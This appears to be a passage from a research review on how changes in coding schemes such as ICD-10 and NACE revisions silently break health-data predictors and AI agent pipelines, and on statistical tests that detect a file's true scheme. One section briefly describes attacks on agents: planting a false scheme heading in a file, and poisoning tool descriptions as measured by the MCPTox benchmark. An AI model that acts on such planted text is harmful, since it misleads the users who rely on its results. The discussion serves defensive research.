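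Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, looked for such jumps in the claims of privately insured Americans under 65, using data on more than 18 million people in every month from 2010 to 2017. In October 2015, the month of the switch, 99.8% of diagnoses used the new codes. The number of people insured, their average age and the balance of the sexes showed no notable break that month, so a change in population is unlikely to explain any jumps.

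Few users of claims data work with 70,000 separate codes. They rely on software that sorts the codes into broader categories, and Ellis and colleagues compared three such grouping systems. The first consists of the WHO's disease chapters. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs the second, which helps to set payments between health plans, and researchers and insurers widely use the third, from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). All three agencies had updated their systems for the new codes. For each category, Ellis and colleagues fitted a line to the monthly rates, allowing for the season, and measured how far it jumped in October 2015:

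| Grouping system | Categories | Categories with a sudden change of 20% or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WHO chapters | 19 | 0 |
| HHS condition categories | 127 | 20 (15.7%) |
| AHRQ clinical categories | 282 | 46 (16.3%) |

Recorded heart attacks showed one of the largest jumps, rising by 131.5% in the HHS system, mainly because the department had started to include a common type, non-ST-elevation infarction, in that category. The AHRQ system had counted this type all along, and its heart attack rate hardly moved. Both systems used the same doctors' records, so the break came from the grouping software and not from the people who assigned the codes.

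Diabetes comes close to the invented example. Under ICD-9-CM, a patient with diabetes and low blood sugar could receive two codes, and the HHS system would not necessarily count this as a complication. ICD-10-CM has a single code for the combination, which the HHS system does count as a complication. After the switch, the prevalence of "diabetes with chronic complications" rose by 92.4% and that of "diabetes without complication" fell by 19.1%. Based on how common the categories were in September 2015, that is about 25 more people per 10,000 in the first and 22 fewer in the second. This is roughly what one would expect if most of the same patients had moved from the second category to the first.

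The effects also continued after October. Coders rarely used some of the more specific codes in 2015 and 2016 but began using them more in 2017. Large changes in trend appeared in 12 of the HHS categories and 27 of the AHRQ ones. In the notation above, g kept changing while s stayed the same. A predictor refitted to the first few months of ICD-10-CM would have learned coding habits that had not yet stabilized.

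Diagnosis counts shifted less among older patients after the switch to ICD-10. *ICD-10 Coding Will Challenge Researchers* (Mainor, Morden and colleagues, 2018) counted diagnoses on all hospital discharges under Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. It compared the last quarter of 2015 with the last quarter of 2014 and subtracted the change that was usual in earlier years. Under the government's definitions of chronic conditions, recorded diagnoses of chronic lung disease rose 3.2%, those of depression fell 1.8% and those of heart attacks stayed level. When other standard lists of conditions were translated with the official equivalence tables, the changes ranged from a fall of 8.9% for irregular heartbeat to a rise of 10.9% for psychoses.

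Asthma was an exception, with a jump of 20%. Clinicians on the team traced it to three codes in the new definition that described chronic obstructive lung disease, and removing those codes eliminated the jump. They found no such mistake for the other conditions. Even definitions that Canadian researchers had carefully matched by hand produced a rise of 8.5 percentage points in dementia. Mainor and colleagues had only three months of data under the new scheme, but they note that a study of the Veterans Administration's health system reached a similar conclusion.

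Tetsu Ohnuma and colleagues at Duke University found even less disruption. They studied about two million people who had a hip or knee replaced between 2011 and 2018. Ohnuma told OTW, an orthopaedics news outlet, that the breaks in most pre-existing conditions were "not clinically meaningful". Heart failure, high blood pressure and obesity showed statistically significant but small breaks. Several surgical complications, including pneumonia and sepsis, also had significant breaks. Ohnuma still advises caution with studies that span the changeover.

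These results are compatible. High blood pressure and obesity are broad conditions, and a patient is likely to stay within a broad category whichever detailed code the doctor picks, just as the WHO chapters barely moved. Breaks are larger where a category depends on a fine distinction, such as whether diabetes has complications. A predictor built on broad groups should therefore lose less accuracy under a new scheme than one built on detailed codes, but it cannot use whatever extra information those codes carried.

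Payment formulas were slow to adapt. Ellis, Martins and colleagues (2019) report in *How the Switch from ICD9 to ICD10 Potentially Affects Risk Adjustment Models* that existing models sorted the new codes into the old categories without changing how much each category adds to a payment. The amount estimated for patients with complicated diabetes under the old codes then applied to a group almost twice as large. None of these studies measured how much money moved as a result. In the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, the formula only divides a given sum among the plans in a region, so a rise that affects all plans alike would largely cancel out.

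Predictors can work well under either the ninth or the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) if they learn from data coded in that revision. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Assessment of a New Framework for Disease Surveillance*, built new categories from ICD-10-CM codes and used them to predict costs and other outcomes. Their model's R², the share of the variation that a model explains, was almost 1.5 times that of the marketplace formula. An earlier study of heart patients, *An administrative data merging solution for dealing with missing data*, fitted separate models of mortality to data under the ninth and tenth revisions, and the two performed almost identically (0.784 and 0.788 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

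### Predictors tested across a change of record system

Counts of diagnoses show that a model's inputs changed, but they don't measure how much worse its predictions became. The clearest measurement of that comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which replaced the record system in its intensive care units in 2008. The new system used different numbers to identify each measurement, so the code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. Researchers around the world use this hospital's records through a public database called MIMIC-III, which shifts each patient's dates at random to protect privacy. They can work out which of the two systems a record came from but not the year of care, so they cannot test how a model trained on one year performs in the next.

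Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained permission to use the real years. They trained four kinds of model to predict from a patient's first 24 hours whether the patient would die in intensive care. For each year, they retrained every model on all earlier records and tested it on that year's records. They did this once with the raw identifiers of 181 measurements and once after clinical experts sorted those identifiers into 68 groups, with identifiers 211 and 220045 both under heart rate. The table gives the largest fall in AUROC after the first test year. AUROC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.

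| Model | Largest fall, raw identifiers | Largest fall, expert groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network that allows for missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Both columns cover the same patients in the same years, so a change in patients or treatment can't explain the difference between them. Grouping also leaves fewer gaps in the data, which may explain part of its advantage, but the models with raw identifiers got worse rapidly in 2008, when the identifiers changed. The remaining falls in the right-hand column could partly reflect real changes in patients and care.

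With annual retraining, only GRU-D began to recover, and that took about two years of new data. Studies of the public database usually shuffle the years together for testing, which would have hidden the problem. When Nestor and colleagues tested this way, the random forest with raw identifiers scored 0.82, compared with an average of 0.76 when it predicted future years. With the expert groups, the scores were 0.86 and 0.85.

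Sorting identifiers by hand takes expert time, and a new hospital would need its own groups. Jen Gong, Tristan Naumann and colleagues had tried to automate the work in 2017, using the same hospital's records. *Leveraging Text Representations for Clinical Predictive Tasks* (Naumann, 2018) describes the method. Software reads the short description attached to each identifier and looks for matching entries in the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies. It records "ankle brachial index left", for example, as the concepts "ankle brachial index" and "left". The predictor then counts concepts instead of identifiers.

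They trained a logistic regression on records from the old system and tested it on records from the new one. For predicting unusually long stays, the AUROC was 0.70 with all the old identifiers, 0.74 with only those that both systems shared, and 0.77 with concepts. Gains in predicting death were smaller, sometimes only about 0.01. Within a single record system, switching to concepts lowered the AUROC by at most 0.008. The method's main weakness was its reliance on descriptions, which were short and, in the old system, full of typing errors and inconsistent abbreviations. When Nestor and colleagues tried a similar automatic mapping, it helped the logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat but not the other two models.

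### Replacing codes with their descriptions

A model can also skip the shared vocabulary and learn from the descriptions directly. Hur, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Heterogeneous Electronic Health Records Systems via Text-Based Code Embedding*, compared this with the usual method. Both turn each recorded event into a list of numbers, called an embedding, from which the rest of the model makes its prediction:

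- Code-based: embedding = E(c), where E is a table with one learned row for each code c.
- Text-based: embedding = B(d), where d is the description of c and B is a model that reads text.

The embedding table E has no row for a code that wasn't in its training data, but the text encoder B can process any description in a language it was trained on. For example, one hospital database records a nitroglycerin infusion as "Nitroglycerin (mcg/min)", while MIMIC-III has three numeric identifiers for it, all with "Nitroglycerin" in their descriptions. E represents these as four unrelated events, whereas B gives them similar embeddings.

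Hur and colleagues tested both methods on five prediction tasks, using MIMIC-III and eICU, a database from intensive care units across the United States. Within a single database, the best text-based models usually matched or beat the best code-based ones. When the researchers moved a model to the other database with little or no further training, the text-based models did better on every task except predicting readmission. The advantage shrank as the models were trained on more data from the new database, since a code-based model can then learn the new rows. Descriptions therefore help most just after a change, when data in the new scheme are scarce.

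The text encoders in that study were tiny by today's standards. Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, pooling seven databases from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. They turned every event into text, dropped columns that held only whole numbers, and had a language model translate Dutch and German words into English. Dropping those columns removes many bare codes, numbers that can mean different things at different hospitals. Across ten prediction tasks, the pooled model did better than models trained on one database and models whose inputs experts had aligned by hand. Translation also worked more reliably than a multilingual text encoder.

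When a model assigns codes to doctors' notes, a change of scheme alters the output it must produce. *Bridging the Version Gap* (2026) states that models trained for one version of the disease classification do not transfer to others, and that a move to the eleventh revision is near. Retraining is slow because most codes are rare. About 70% of the codes in the paper's data occur fewer than ten times.

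In *Laya-IsoToken*, Zeqiang Wang (2026) tried to avoid retraining by matching phrases in the notes to official code descriptions. The system learned from notes coded in the ninth revision and then received only the public list of codes and descriptions for the tenth. Its F1 was 62.6% on the ninth revision and 32.2% on the tenth. The tenth-revision test also involved different patients and more than four times as many codes, so the change of scheme doesn't account for the whole drop. F1 rose to 50.8% when only the first three characters of a code had to be right, which suggests that the system often found the right disease but the wrong variant. Related codes have similar descriptions, so the same phrase in a note can match several of them. Adding a language model with 31 billion parameters to check the proposed codes raised F1 for full codes to 40.6% on a sample of 1,000 notes. The study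 did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

### What descriptions leave unsolved

Descriptions solve the problem of different identifiers for the same thing, but using them still requires knowing the source scheme. If a program looks up industry code 3821 in the wrong revision, the model reading the text receives a clear description of the wrong industry.

A short description may also omit the boundary that moved. The category is called "Construction" in both versions of NACE, though only one includes property developers. Naumann describes a database of heart operations that once had separate variables for a history of smoking and for current smoking, and later replaced them with one for "current or recent" smokers. A model that reads the variable names would rightly place all three close together, but someone who gave up smoking 20 years ago has a "yes" under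 the first and a "no" under the last. Reading the names cannot recover that distinction from the later records. Converting databases to a common format spares researchers from adapting a model to each local code, but *External validation of existing dementia prediction models on observational health data* raises a related concern that inaccurate mappings may have reduced the models' accuracy.

Some categories depend on rules that their descriptions leave out. Zeqiang Wang also had the system predict the groups that determine what Medicare pays for a hospital stay. Many of these groups divide one clinical condition into levels of severity, according to separate billing rules. The system chose the exact group for 6.4% of stays, and for 14.7% when all severity levels of a condition were treated as one group. Descriptions also leave out coding habits. If one hospital has more financial reason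 than another to record secondary conditions, a missing code means something different at each hospital, even though the descriptions are the same.

The outcome can differ between institutions too. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) trained models on Taiwan's national insurance records and adapted them to American hospital data with few examples. Predictions of new disease, such as heart attacks, lupus and pancreatic cancer, transferred well, but predictions of intensive care admission and readmission depended more on the hospital. A plausible reason is that diseases develop similarly in both countries, while admission decisions depend on local practice and free beds. The experiments did not isolate the cause. If this explanation is right, P(y | z) itself differs between the two places, and the predictor would be wrong even if the codes were translated perfectly.

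## How a misread category passes through an agent pipeline unnoticed

Each step in an agent pipeline works on the output of the one before, so a misread category can spread from a query into a joined table, then a rate, and finally a decision. Software checks the data at most of these steps, but usually only for faults such as a missing file, a wrong data type or a value outside the permitted list. A misread category can pass all these checks and cause a silent error, which is a wrong result that no check detects.

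Suppose a labour inspectorate asks an agent to find the industries that had more than 25 accidents per 1,000 workers in 2026 and to schedule inspections in them. The agent has a file of accidents and a file of workers, both by four-digit NACE code. The inspectorate's files follow the European timetable, under which accident statistics switch to NACE Rev. 2.1 a year after the labour force survey does. In the 2026 data, code 38.21 therefore means waste treatment and disposal in the accident file but materials recovery in the file of workers.

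### Finding and filtering the data

The agent must first choose its files, and it may know little about them beyond their names and column headings. *EcoTable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines tables to answer questions in plain language. As a first filter, a small language model scores each table by comparing the question with the table's column names. Both of the inspectorate's files would score well, since each has a column called "nace" and another with the right kind of count. The revision doesn't affect the score unless a column name mentions it.

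Next, the agent writes a query for the industries it wants. The database checks that the query is well formed and that the column exists, then returns the rows with the requested code. A query for 38.21 returns rows from either file because the code is valid in both revisions.

An error can go unnoticed even when the agent searches for a code that the other scheme lacks. The database usually returns an empty table rather than an error message, and the agent can take this to mean that nothing of the kind exists.

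This happened in *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,931 questions of the sort that clinicians ask about a single patient. The answers are in real, anonymised hospital records. FHIR is a standard format for exchanging health records. Lee and colleagues tested four models (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B) in five agent designs, which differed in how the agent fetched records, whether it could take several turns and whether it could run code. The best design fetched all the patient's records of a chosen type and searched them with code over several turns. With this design, o4-mini answered 50% of the questions correctly, and the other three models answered between 44% and 47%.

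In one benchmark question, an agent had to find when a patient's respiratory rate was first below 23 that day. It searched for 9279-1, the code for respiratory rate in LOINC, an international vocabulary for measurements and laboratory tests. The hospital's data used a local code, 220210, and because of this scheme mismatch the query found nothing. The agent answered that there was no such observation, although the records contained a reading of 21 breaths a minute at 2 a.m. The empty result didn't reveal the mismatch, because about 24% of the benchmark's questions have an empty correct answer and an agent can't treat every empty result as an error.

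Lee and colleagues don't count how often this happened, but their results for questions about observations, such as vital signs and laboratory tests, give a hint. When o4-mini had one chance to fetch all records of a chosen type, it retrieved 41% of the relevant ones on average. When it wrote its own queries, it retrieved less than 9% and answered under 2% of these questions correctly. Wrong codes probably explain part of the gap, but wrong dates or other conditions that made the queries too narrow could also have contributed.

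Agents also often filtered laboratory results by their readable text instead of the standard code, which gave wrong or incomplete answers. This only resembles a scheme mismatch, because the text and the code can belong to the same scheme. For instance, the hospital's records spell one drug both "Lorazepam" and "LORazepam", and an exact search for either spelling misses the other. Two more of the published errors also only resemble a mismatch. One agent looked for ostomy output measurements among the patient's procedures and counted none, although the observation records contained 68. Another looked for famotidine prescriptions in the wrong field and also reported zero. A doctor who received either answer would have had no obvious reason to question it.

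### Joining tables

The inspectorate's agent now has to match accidents to workers, and it uses the "nace" column in both files. Software that looks for joinable columns typically checks whether they hold the same type of data and have overlapping values. Codes that appear in both revisions count towards the overlap even if their meaning changed, so 38.21 makes the join look safer. The join then matches accidents at waste treatment plants with the number of workers in materials recovery.

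*Beyond Document Retrieval*, by Ahmed (2026), describes the same kind of error in company databases. Two tables have an identifier column with the same name, but it holds an account number in one and a service identifier in the other. A query that joins the tables on that column runs normally but returns the wrong combinations of records. In a related error, the agent leaves out a step that translates one identifier into another, and some records drop out of a result that still looks complete. Unlike the first error, this one can occur without a true homonym, a single name with two meanings. Ahmed derived both errors from an analysis of how such systems work, not from observed failures, so the paper doesn't show how often they occur. Its one experiment uses 21 questions on invented data and mainly tests access permissions.

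*EcoTable* provides some evidence from actual errors. Wang and colleagues reviewed 100 language-model errors and compared GPT-4o, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek 3.2. When the models had to judge whether two columns could be joined, the researchers attributed 68%, 53% and 45% of their errors, respectively, to misunderstanding what the data meant, and the rest to a lack of specialist knowledge. For example, a model may join a factory's internal part numbers to a supplier's when the columns have similar names and share values such as PN-8832, even though the numbers come from unrelated systems. This is a true scheme mismatch, and the shared value misleads the model in the same way as 38.21 does in the inspectorate's files.

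Models can also reject a correct link. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that fails to match the code 541511 in one column with "Computer Programming" in another, which they treat as the same thing. Rejecting a good link loses data, which someone may notice sooner than a false match. In this example, though, the model might have been right to reject the link, because 541511 is the North American industry code for firms that provide custom computer programming services, while the second column is called "Course_Name" and appears to list courses.

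The same models also wrote code to make columns compatible before joining them. Only 8% to 13% of the errors at this stage made the code fail when it ran. In one error that didn't, the model replaced "Google Cloud LLC" with "Alphabet Inc." and so merged a subsidiary's financial records with its parent's, although the two are separate legal entities for tax purposes. This is similar to a misread category but not an example of one. It resembles the confusion between companies and establishments, where the label is right but the unit is wrong.

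### Computing the result

With the tables joined, the agent divides accidents by workers. Some invented figures show what happens to 38.21:

| Calculation | Accidents | Workers | Accidents per 1,000 workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct: waste treatment and disposal in both files | 600 | 20,000 | 30 |
| Agent's: workers taken from materials recovery | 600 | 40,000 | 15 |

A program can check that no figure is missing and that the number of workers isn't zero. It could also reject an absurd rate, such as more accidents than workers. But 15 per 1,000 is an ordinary rate for an industry, and since it is below 25, the agent leaves waste treatment off its list.

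In *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) looked for queries that ran properly but computed something other than what the user had asked for. They gave an agent based on GPT-4o 236 requests about financial, personnel and public safety data, and inspected each query and its result by hand. They judged that the agent had misinterpreted 153 of the requests (65%). They found similar rates on two sets of requests from BIRD, a public benchmark of database questions, where the agent misinterpreted 19 of 31 requests (61%) and 88 of 130 (68%).

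Most of these failures only resemble misread categories. For example, an agent asked for the intersections with the highest fatality rate may rank them by number of deaths, which favours busy intersections. Some of the requests have no single correct reading. Mahmud and Kandogan count a fixed limit of 10,000 for "unusually large withdrawals" as a failure and prefer a limit based on the average and spread of the data, but a bank might reasonably choose either. The 65% therefore depends partly on their judgement, and GPT-4o is several generations old.

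The closest class is "policy grounding", which made up 19% of the failures, or about 29 cases. In these cases, a term such as "reportable incident" had an official definition in a policy or regulation, but the agent made up a threshold from the data. It had descriptions of the columns and some sample values, but not the policies. This is similar to what the models did when they had to explain a bare 3821 and supplied their own meaning. It isn't semantic override, because the agent had no definition to ignore.

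### Writing back and acting

The inspectorate's agent now enters "below threshold" beside 38.21 in a register of industries. The register accepts the entry because the code is on its list and the status is a permitted one. An inspector who reads the entry later sees only the finding, and is unlikely to look up the number of workers used to calculate it. If the register uses Rev. 2.1, the inspector will also think the entry is about materials recovery. The waste treatment plants, which have 30 accidents per 1,000 workers, don't get a visit.

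In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write to business systems by simulating a company in which 11 agents in six departments share 300 tasks, such as handling IT incidents, updating personnel cases and approving requests. For tasks that change records, they compared the company's databases before and after, so an agent couldn't succeed just by reporting that it had finished. Of the 12 models tested in May 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most tasks, 62%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 53% and GPT-5.4 completed 42%.

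A common mistake was to choose the right tool but give it the wrong value from a fixed list. In one task, the agent had to open an incident in the category "software" but left the category out, so the system filled in its default, "inquiry-help". In another, the agent had to link an article to an incident as a solution that staff had "applied". It used the wrong field name, so the system ignored the value and recorded the article as "suggested". Both writes succeeded, and the resulting entries were valid.

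These errors all occurred within one company's own scheme, so they only resemble a mismatch between institutions. But the same defaults would hide a real mismatch, because they replace an unknown code with a valid entry, and the agent never sees the error that rejecting the code would have produced. The default category then fills up with unrelated cases, much like the residual categories in official schemes.

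Yu and colleagues also describe an error that spread through a whole workflow. The task was to update an existing incident, INC_051, and complete several related steps. The agent searched for INC_051 with a tool that expects a different kind of identifier, found nothing, concluded that the incident didn't exist and created a new one, INC_101. Other agents then updated a personnel case, sent an email, set up a meeting and linked an article, all based on the new incident. They did this work correctly, which made the result look more convincing. The failure came from two kinds of identifier within one system, so it is close to a scheme mismatch but doesn't involve a second institution.

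In the multi-stage workflows, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 78% of the stages but only 50% of the workflows. Agents often passed on a task without the information the next agent needed, such as the text of an article it was supposed to publish. A note that a file uses NACE Rev. 2 could easily get lost in the same way.

### Why later checks miss the error

Five format checks are no better than one at catching a valid code with the wrong meaning, because none of them can detect it. Adding checks helps when each has some chance of catching the error. Five checks that each had an independent 40% chance would together catch 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, of errors. Later checks also have less information to work with. The original file may give its revision in its name or notes, but the joined table may contain only the codes, and the final list of industries to inspect doesn't include 38.21 at all.

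An agent could in principle notice what a format check can't. Mazumder and Lia (2026) tested this with *AgentCheck*, a tool that records an agent's run and then repeats it with one tool response changed. They used 12 kinds of fault, with ten scenarios for each. Four were visible failures, such as a timeout or a renamed field. Four were defects in the data that came with no error message: outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results. The other four were security problems, such as hidden instructions. The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 40, that each agent handled properly:

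| Model | Visible failures | Data defects without an error | Security problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (same totals in two set-ups) | 40 | 19 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26 | 13 | 38 |

In AgentCheck, every agent did worst on data defects that raised no error, but all of them handled every scenario with a renamed or missing field. An agent that copes when "nace" becomes "industry" may still have trouble when the column keeps its name and the codes change meaning. AgentCheck has no fault type for that, so its results only cover problems similar to a scheme mismatch.

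Of the failures Mazumder and Lia tested, outdated data is the closest to a misread category. In one scenario, the user asked for India's most recent population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, about 1.21 billion, along with the year. Three of the five agents presented the figure as current and didn't act on the year, which was in the response just as a revision number might be in a file. Having the agent retry failed calls raised Llama's score on timeouts from three to ten out of ten, but its score on outdated data went from four to three, as one would expect if the tool returns the same figure again. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data scenarios themselves and say that readers should treat the findings as a hypothesis.

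Stronger agents also make silent errors. Zhang and Branson (2026), in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, asked Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.4) to convert the data from eight studies of mouse brains into a common format. The agents had each study's paper and code as well as its data. The converted data was then used to train a decoder, a program that uses brain activity to predict what the mouse was doing or seeing. Each agent tried each dataset three times. All 48 runs produced files in the right format and trained the decoder, but only 11 passed every check on the results, such as the number of neurons and the decoder's accuracy.

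Some of the other 37 runs made different but defensible choices. But one run averaged brain activity over 750-millisecond periods, which removed much of the detail the data were meant to preserve. This made the decoder more accurate, so a check on its accuracy would have favoured the error.

Two of Zhang and Branson's classes of error concern what the data mean. The agent either assumed that a field followed a common convention when it didn't, or trusted an ambiguous variable name without checking it against other information. Both errors resemble misreading another institution's label, since each laboratory names its variables in its own way. But these names aren't categories in a classification scheme, and the study's other classes of error concern choices about filtering, timing and processing, so the figure of 11 out of 48 isn't a rate for misread codes.

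Newer models did better. With Opus 5 and revised instructions, Claude Code averaged 91% on the individual decisions, but some runs still contained errors that spoiled the final dataset.

Adding a second agent as a reviewer may not help much. Zhang and Branson had agents judge decisions that a human expert had rated. Without a reference solution, Claude caught 28% of the mistakes the expert had found and Codex caught 56%, and most of their objections were to decisions the expert had accepted. With a reference solution written by an expert, they caught 72% and 86%. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure in software repair, where reviewing agents did not stop insecure code that had passed its tests. In the inspectorate's case, a reviewer that saw only the two files would have no more information about their revisions than the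 first agent had.

### False declarations of a scheme

A careful agent could avoid the mistake if each file correctly stated its revision. But if a statistical office updated its file template before recoding the data, it would publish Rev. 2 codes under the heading "NACE Rev. 2.1". An agent that followed the heading would misread 38.21, while one that ignored it and assumed the older revision would happen to be right.

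Someone could also plant a false heading. This would leave every record unchanged and every code valid, so comparing the records with the originals would show no differences. The agent would misread the data because it trusted the heading.

Researchers have studied a related problem in tool descriptions. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that gives the model a written description of what each tool does. Mazumder and Lia cite an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, in which attacks through altered descriptions succeeded 72.8% of the time against the most susceptible agent, and agents rarely refused outright. The agents in Mazumder and Lia's own test did better, properly handling 46 of 50 scenarios with altered descriptions and 49 of 50 in which a tool's response contained a made-up fact.

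These better results may not carry over to a false statement about which classification scheme a file uses. An instruction to send private data elsewhere is out of place in a tool's description, and a model may recognise a made-up fact from its general knowledge. But a good description should contain a statement like "industry codes follow NACE Rev. 2.1", and the model can't use general knowledge to check whether it is true of a particular file. None of AgentCheck's 12 fault types specifically covers a false statement of this kind.

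Antivirus companies name and group malicious programs by their own conventions, so two companies' counts of the same family may cover different programs. Ratings of software flaws also depend on which version of a scoring system was used. The US National Vulnerability Database has used two versions of a system that runs from 0 to 10. Under version 2, scores from 7.0 to 10.0 are all "High", the top rating, whereas version 3 has a separate "Critical" rating for scores above 8.9. If a list of version 2 ratings is labelled as version 3, by accident or deliberately, an agent that has to repair critical flaws first will find none and move on.

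## Detecting that an input was coded under a different scheme

Someone who receives a coded file can test the codes instead of trusting the heading. The easiest test requires only a list of valid codes. Others require past data, and the strongest requires recoding the original records, such as death certificates.

### Why a declared scheme isn't enough

These tests are needed because not every file correctly identifies its scheme, although many do. The field that holds this information can disappear. *April 2021 TUV update* (Cotterlaz, 2021) describes such a case at CEPII, a French research centre that calculates the unit values of traded goods from customs data in Comtrade, the United Nations trade database. These data used to include which revision of the Harmonized System, the international list of traded goods, each country had used. The version for 2015 to 2019 did not, so CEPII had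 to recover the revisions from another Comtrade dataset.

A dataset can also have a field for the coding scheme that may not reliably identify it. ResDAC's *Diagnosis E Version Code (Earlier Version)*, from a centre that helps researchers use Medicare data, describes a field that should show whether a code belongs to ICD-9 or ICD-10. The field contains values only for 2009 and 2010, several years before American hospitals adopted ICD-10, and the key defines an empty field as ICD-9. An empty field could therefore mean either that the record was coded in ICD-9 or that nobody noted the scheme.

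When no field names the coding scheme, the date can sometimes identify it. *Reused ICD9CM codes in ICD10CM*, a discussion on a forum for health data researchers, advises treating American codes from before 1 October 2015 as ICD-9-CM and later ones as ICD-10-CM. This works because nearly all American diagnoses switched in the same month. It would not work for international trade. *Tackling Discrepancies in Trade Data* (Bustos, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) reports that countries used five versions of the product lists in 2007, from that year's new Harmonized System to a much older United Nations scheme.

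### Checking codes against a list

A validity check tests whether each code exists in the expected scheme. If 80% of the records in a file coded under another scheme have codes that also exist in the expected one, *n* independent records all pass with probability 0.8ⁿ. That is about 0.33 for five records, 0.11 for ten and 0.01 for twenty.

Real records are often not independent. Twenty accident reports from one factory share one industry code, so the chance that all of them pass is 0.8, the same as for a single report. A code that exists in both schemes with different meanings always passes, so a file of NACE Rev. 2 data that contained only the codes 38.21, 38.22 and 38.31 would pass a check against the Rev. 2.1 list however many records it had.

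A single rejection is weak evidence, since it could be a typing error. If 1% of codes contain typing errors that make them invalid, a local file of 1,000 records will produce about ten rejections, while the foreign file will produce about 200. The rejection rate is therefore more informative than any one rejection. A script that drops unknown codes discards this evidence.

The American disease codes show how much the test depends on its settings. *Risk of Duplicate ICD Codes for Orthopedic and Injury Related Research* found that 469 of the 14,567 codes in ICD-9-CM also appear in ICD-10-CM once the dots are removed. That is only 3.2%, but some of the shared codes are common. V700 means a routine medical examination in the ninth revision and a bus driver injured in a collision with a pedestrian or animal in the tenth. A researcher studying hip fractures caused by weak bones might exclude patients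 with traffic accident codes, and could then exclude people because they had been to a check-up.

A strict check would catch V700, because ICD-10-CM requires more characters for a transport accident. The article treats all 430 shared codes that begin with V as invalid in ICD-10-CM for this reason. A strict check would still miss the other 39 shared codes, which begin with E and describe causes of injury in ICD-9-CM but metabolic disorders in ICD-10-CM. A check that accepts incomplete codes would miss all 469. Even a strict check can miss V codes in other versions of ICD-10. For example, the lookup tables in medicalcoder, a package for the statistical language R, list V76.49 as cancer screening in ICD-9-CM and as an injury to someone getting on or off a bus in the Australian version of ICD-10.

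Medicalcoder also shows how a validity check can flag an ambiguous code. Given "7993", it confirms that the code is valid but warns that it could be either a diagnosis (799.3) or a procedure (79.93), both in the ninth revision. The package can also reveal that a record was coded under an outdated edition of the right scheme. By default it accepts any code that was ever valid, but if the user supplies the year, it rejects 516.3 in a record from 2012, because eight longer codes replaced that code after 2011.

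Some checks are looser by design. UN Comtrade tests non-standard product codes at six digits, then four, then two. Any check that accepts a two-digit match will pass almost any code from another scheme, because nearly every number from 01 to 97 is a chapter of the Harmonized System.

### Comparing how well each scheme explains the codes

Codes that are valid in two schemes may still be much more common in one of them. Given a list of candidate schemes, Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each scheme *s*:

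P(s | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ P(s) × P(c₁ | s) × … × P(cₙ | s)

P(s) is the probability of the scheme before anyone looks at the codes, and P(c | s) is the share of records that have code *c* in a typical file under that scheme. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

Take a file of firms in waste recovery and disposal, and suppose that 30% of such firms have the code 38.21 under NACE Rev. 2 but 60% do under Rev. 2.1. (These figures are invented.) The file actually uses Rev. 2, but the analyst doesn't know this and gives both revisions a starting probability of 0.5. If three of ten firms have the code, the likelihood is 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, or about 0.0022, under Rev. 2 and 0.6³ × 0.4⁷, or about 0.00035, under Rev. 2.1. The table gives this result along with three others:

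| File, in fact coded in Rev. 2 | Firms with 38.21 | Odds | Probability of Rev. 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One firm | 1 | 2 to 1 for Rev. 2.1 | 33% |
| Ten firms | 3 | 6 to 1 for Rev. 2 | 86% |
| Fifty firms | 15 | 9,800 to 1 for Rev. 2 | Over 99.9% |
| Fifty firms, region with many treatment plants | 28 | 1,200 to 1 for Rev. 2.1 | Under 0.1% |

With fifty typical firms, the test identifies the scheme even though every code is a homonym, which a validity check could not do. With only one firm, the test points to the wrong revision, and outside information helps more. If the analyst knows the European timetable and gives Rev. 2 a starting probability of 0.9, the probability of Rev. 2 after testing the single firm is 82%.

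A declared scheme can enter the calculation in the same way. Suppose the file's heading gives the scheme as Rev. 2.1, and the analyst believes that such headings are right 99% of the time. The fifty typical firms would still raise the probability of Rev. 2 to about 99%. The heading should therefore decide a case with few records, but the records in a large file can outweigh it.

The last row of the table shows a more serious failure. The region really does have more treatment plants, but the formula attributes the difference to the scheme because it allows for no other explanation. With these figures, it will favour Rev. 2.1 for any large file in which more than about 45% of firms have the code. More data from the same region only makes the wrong answer look more certain. An analyst can reduce this risk by taking the expected shares from similar regions and letting them vary, but will then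 need more records to reach a conclusion. A new scheme may have no past files, in which case the analyst would have to estimate the shares by translating old data through a concordance table.

The formula also compares only the schemes on the list. If the file uses a scheme that isn't listed, one of the candidates may still get nearly all of the probability, so it helps to check whether the winning scheme explains the data well.

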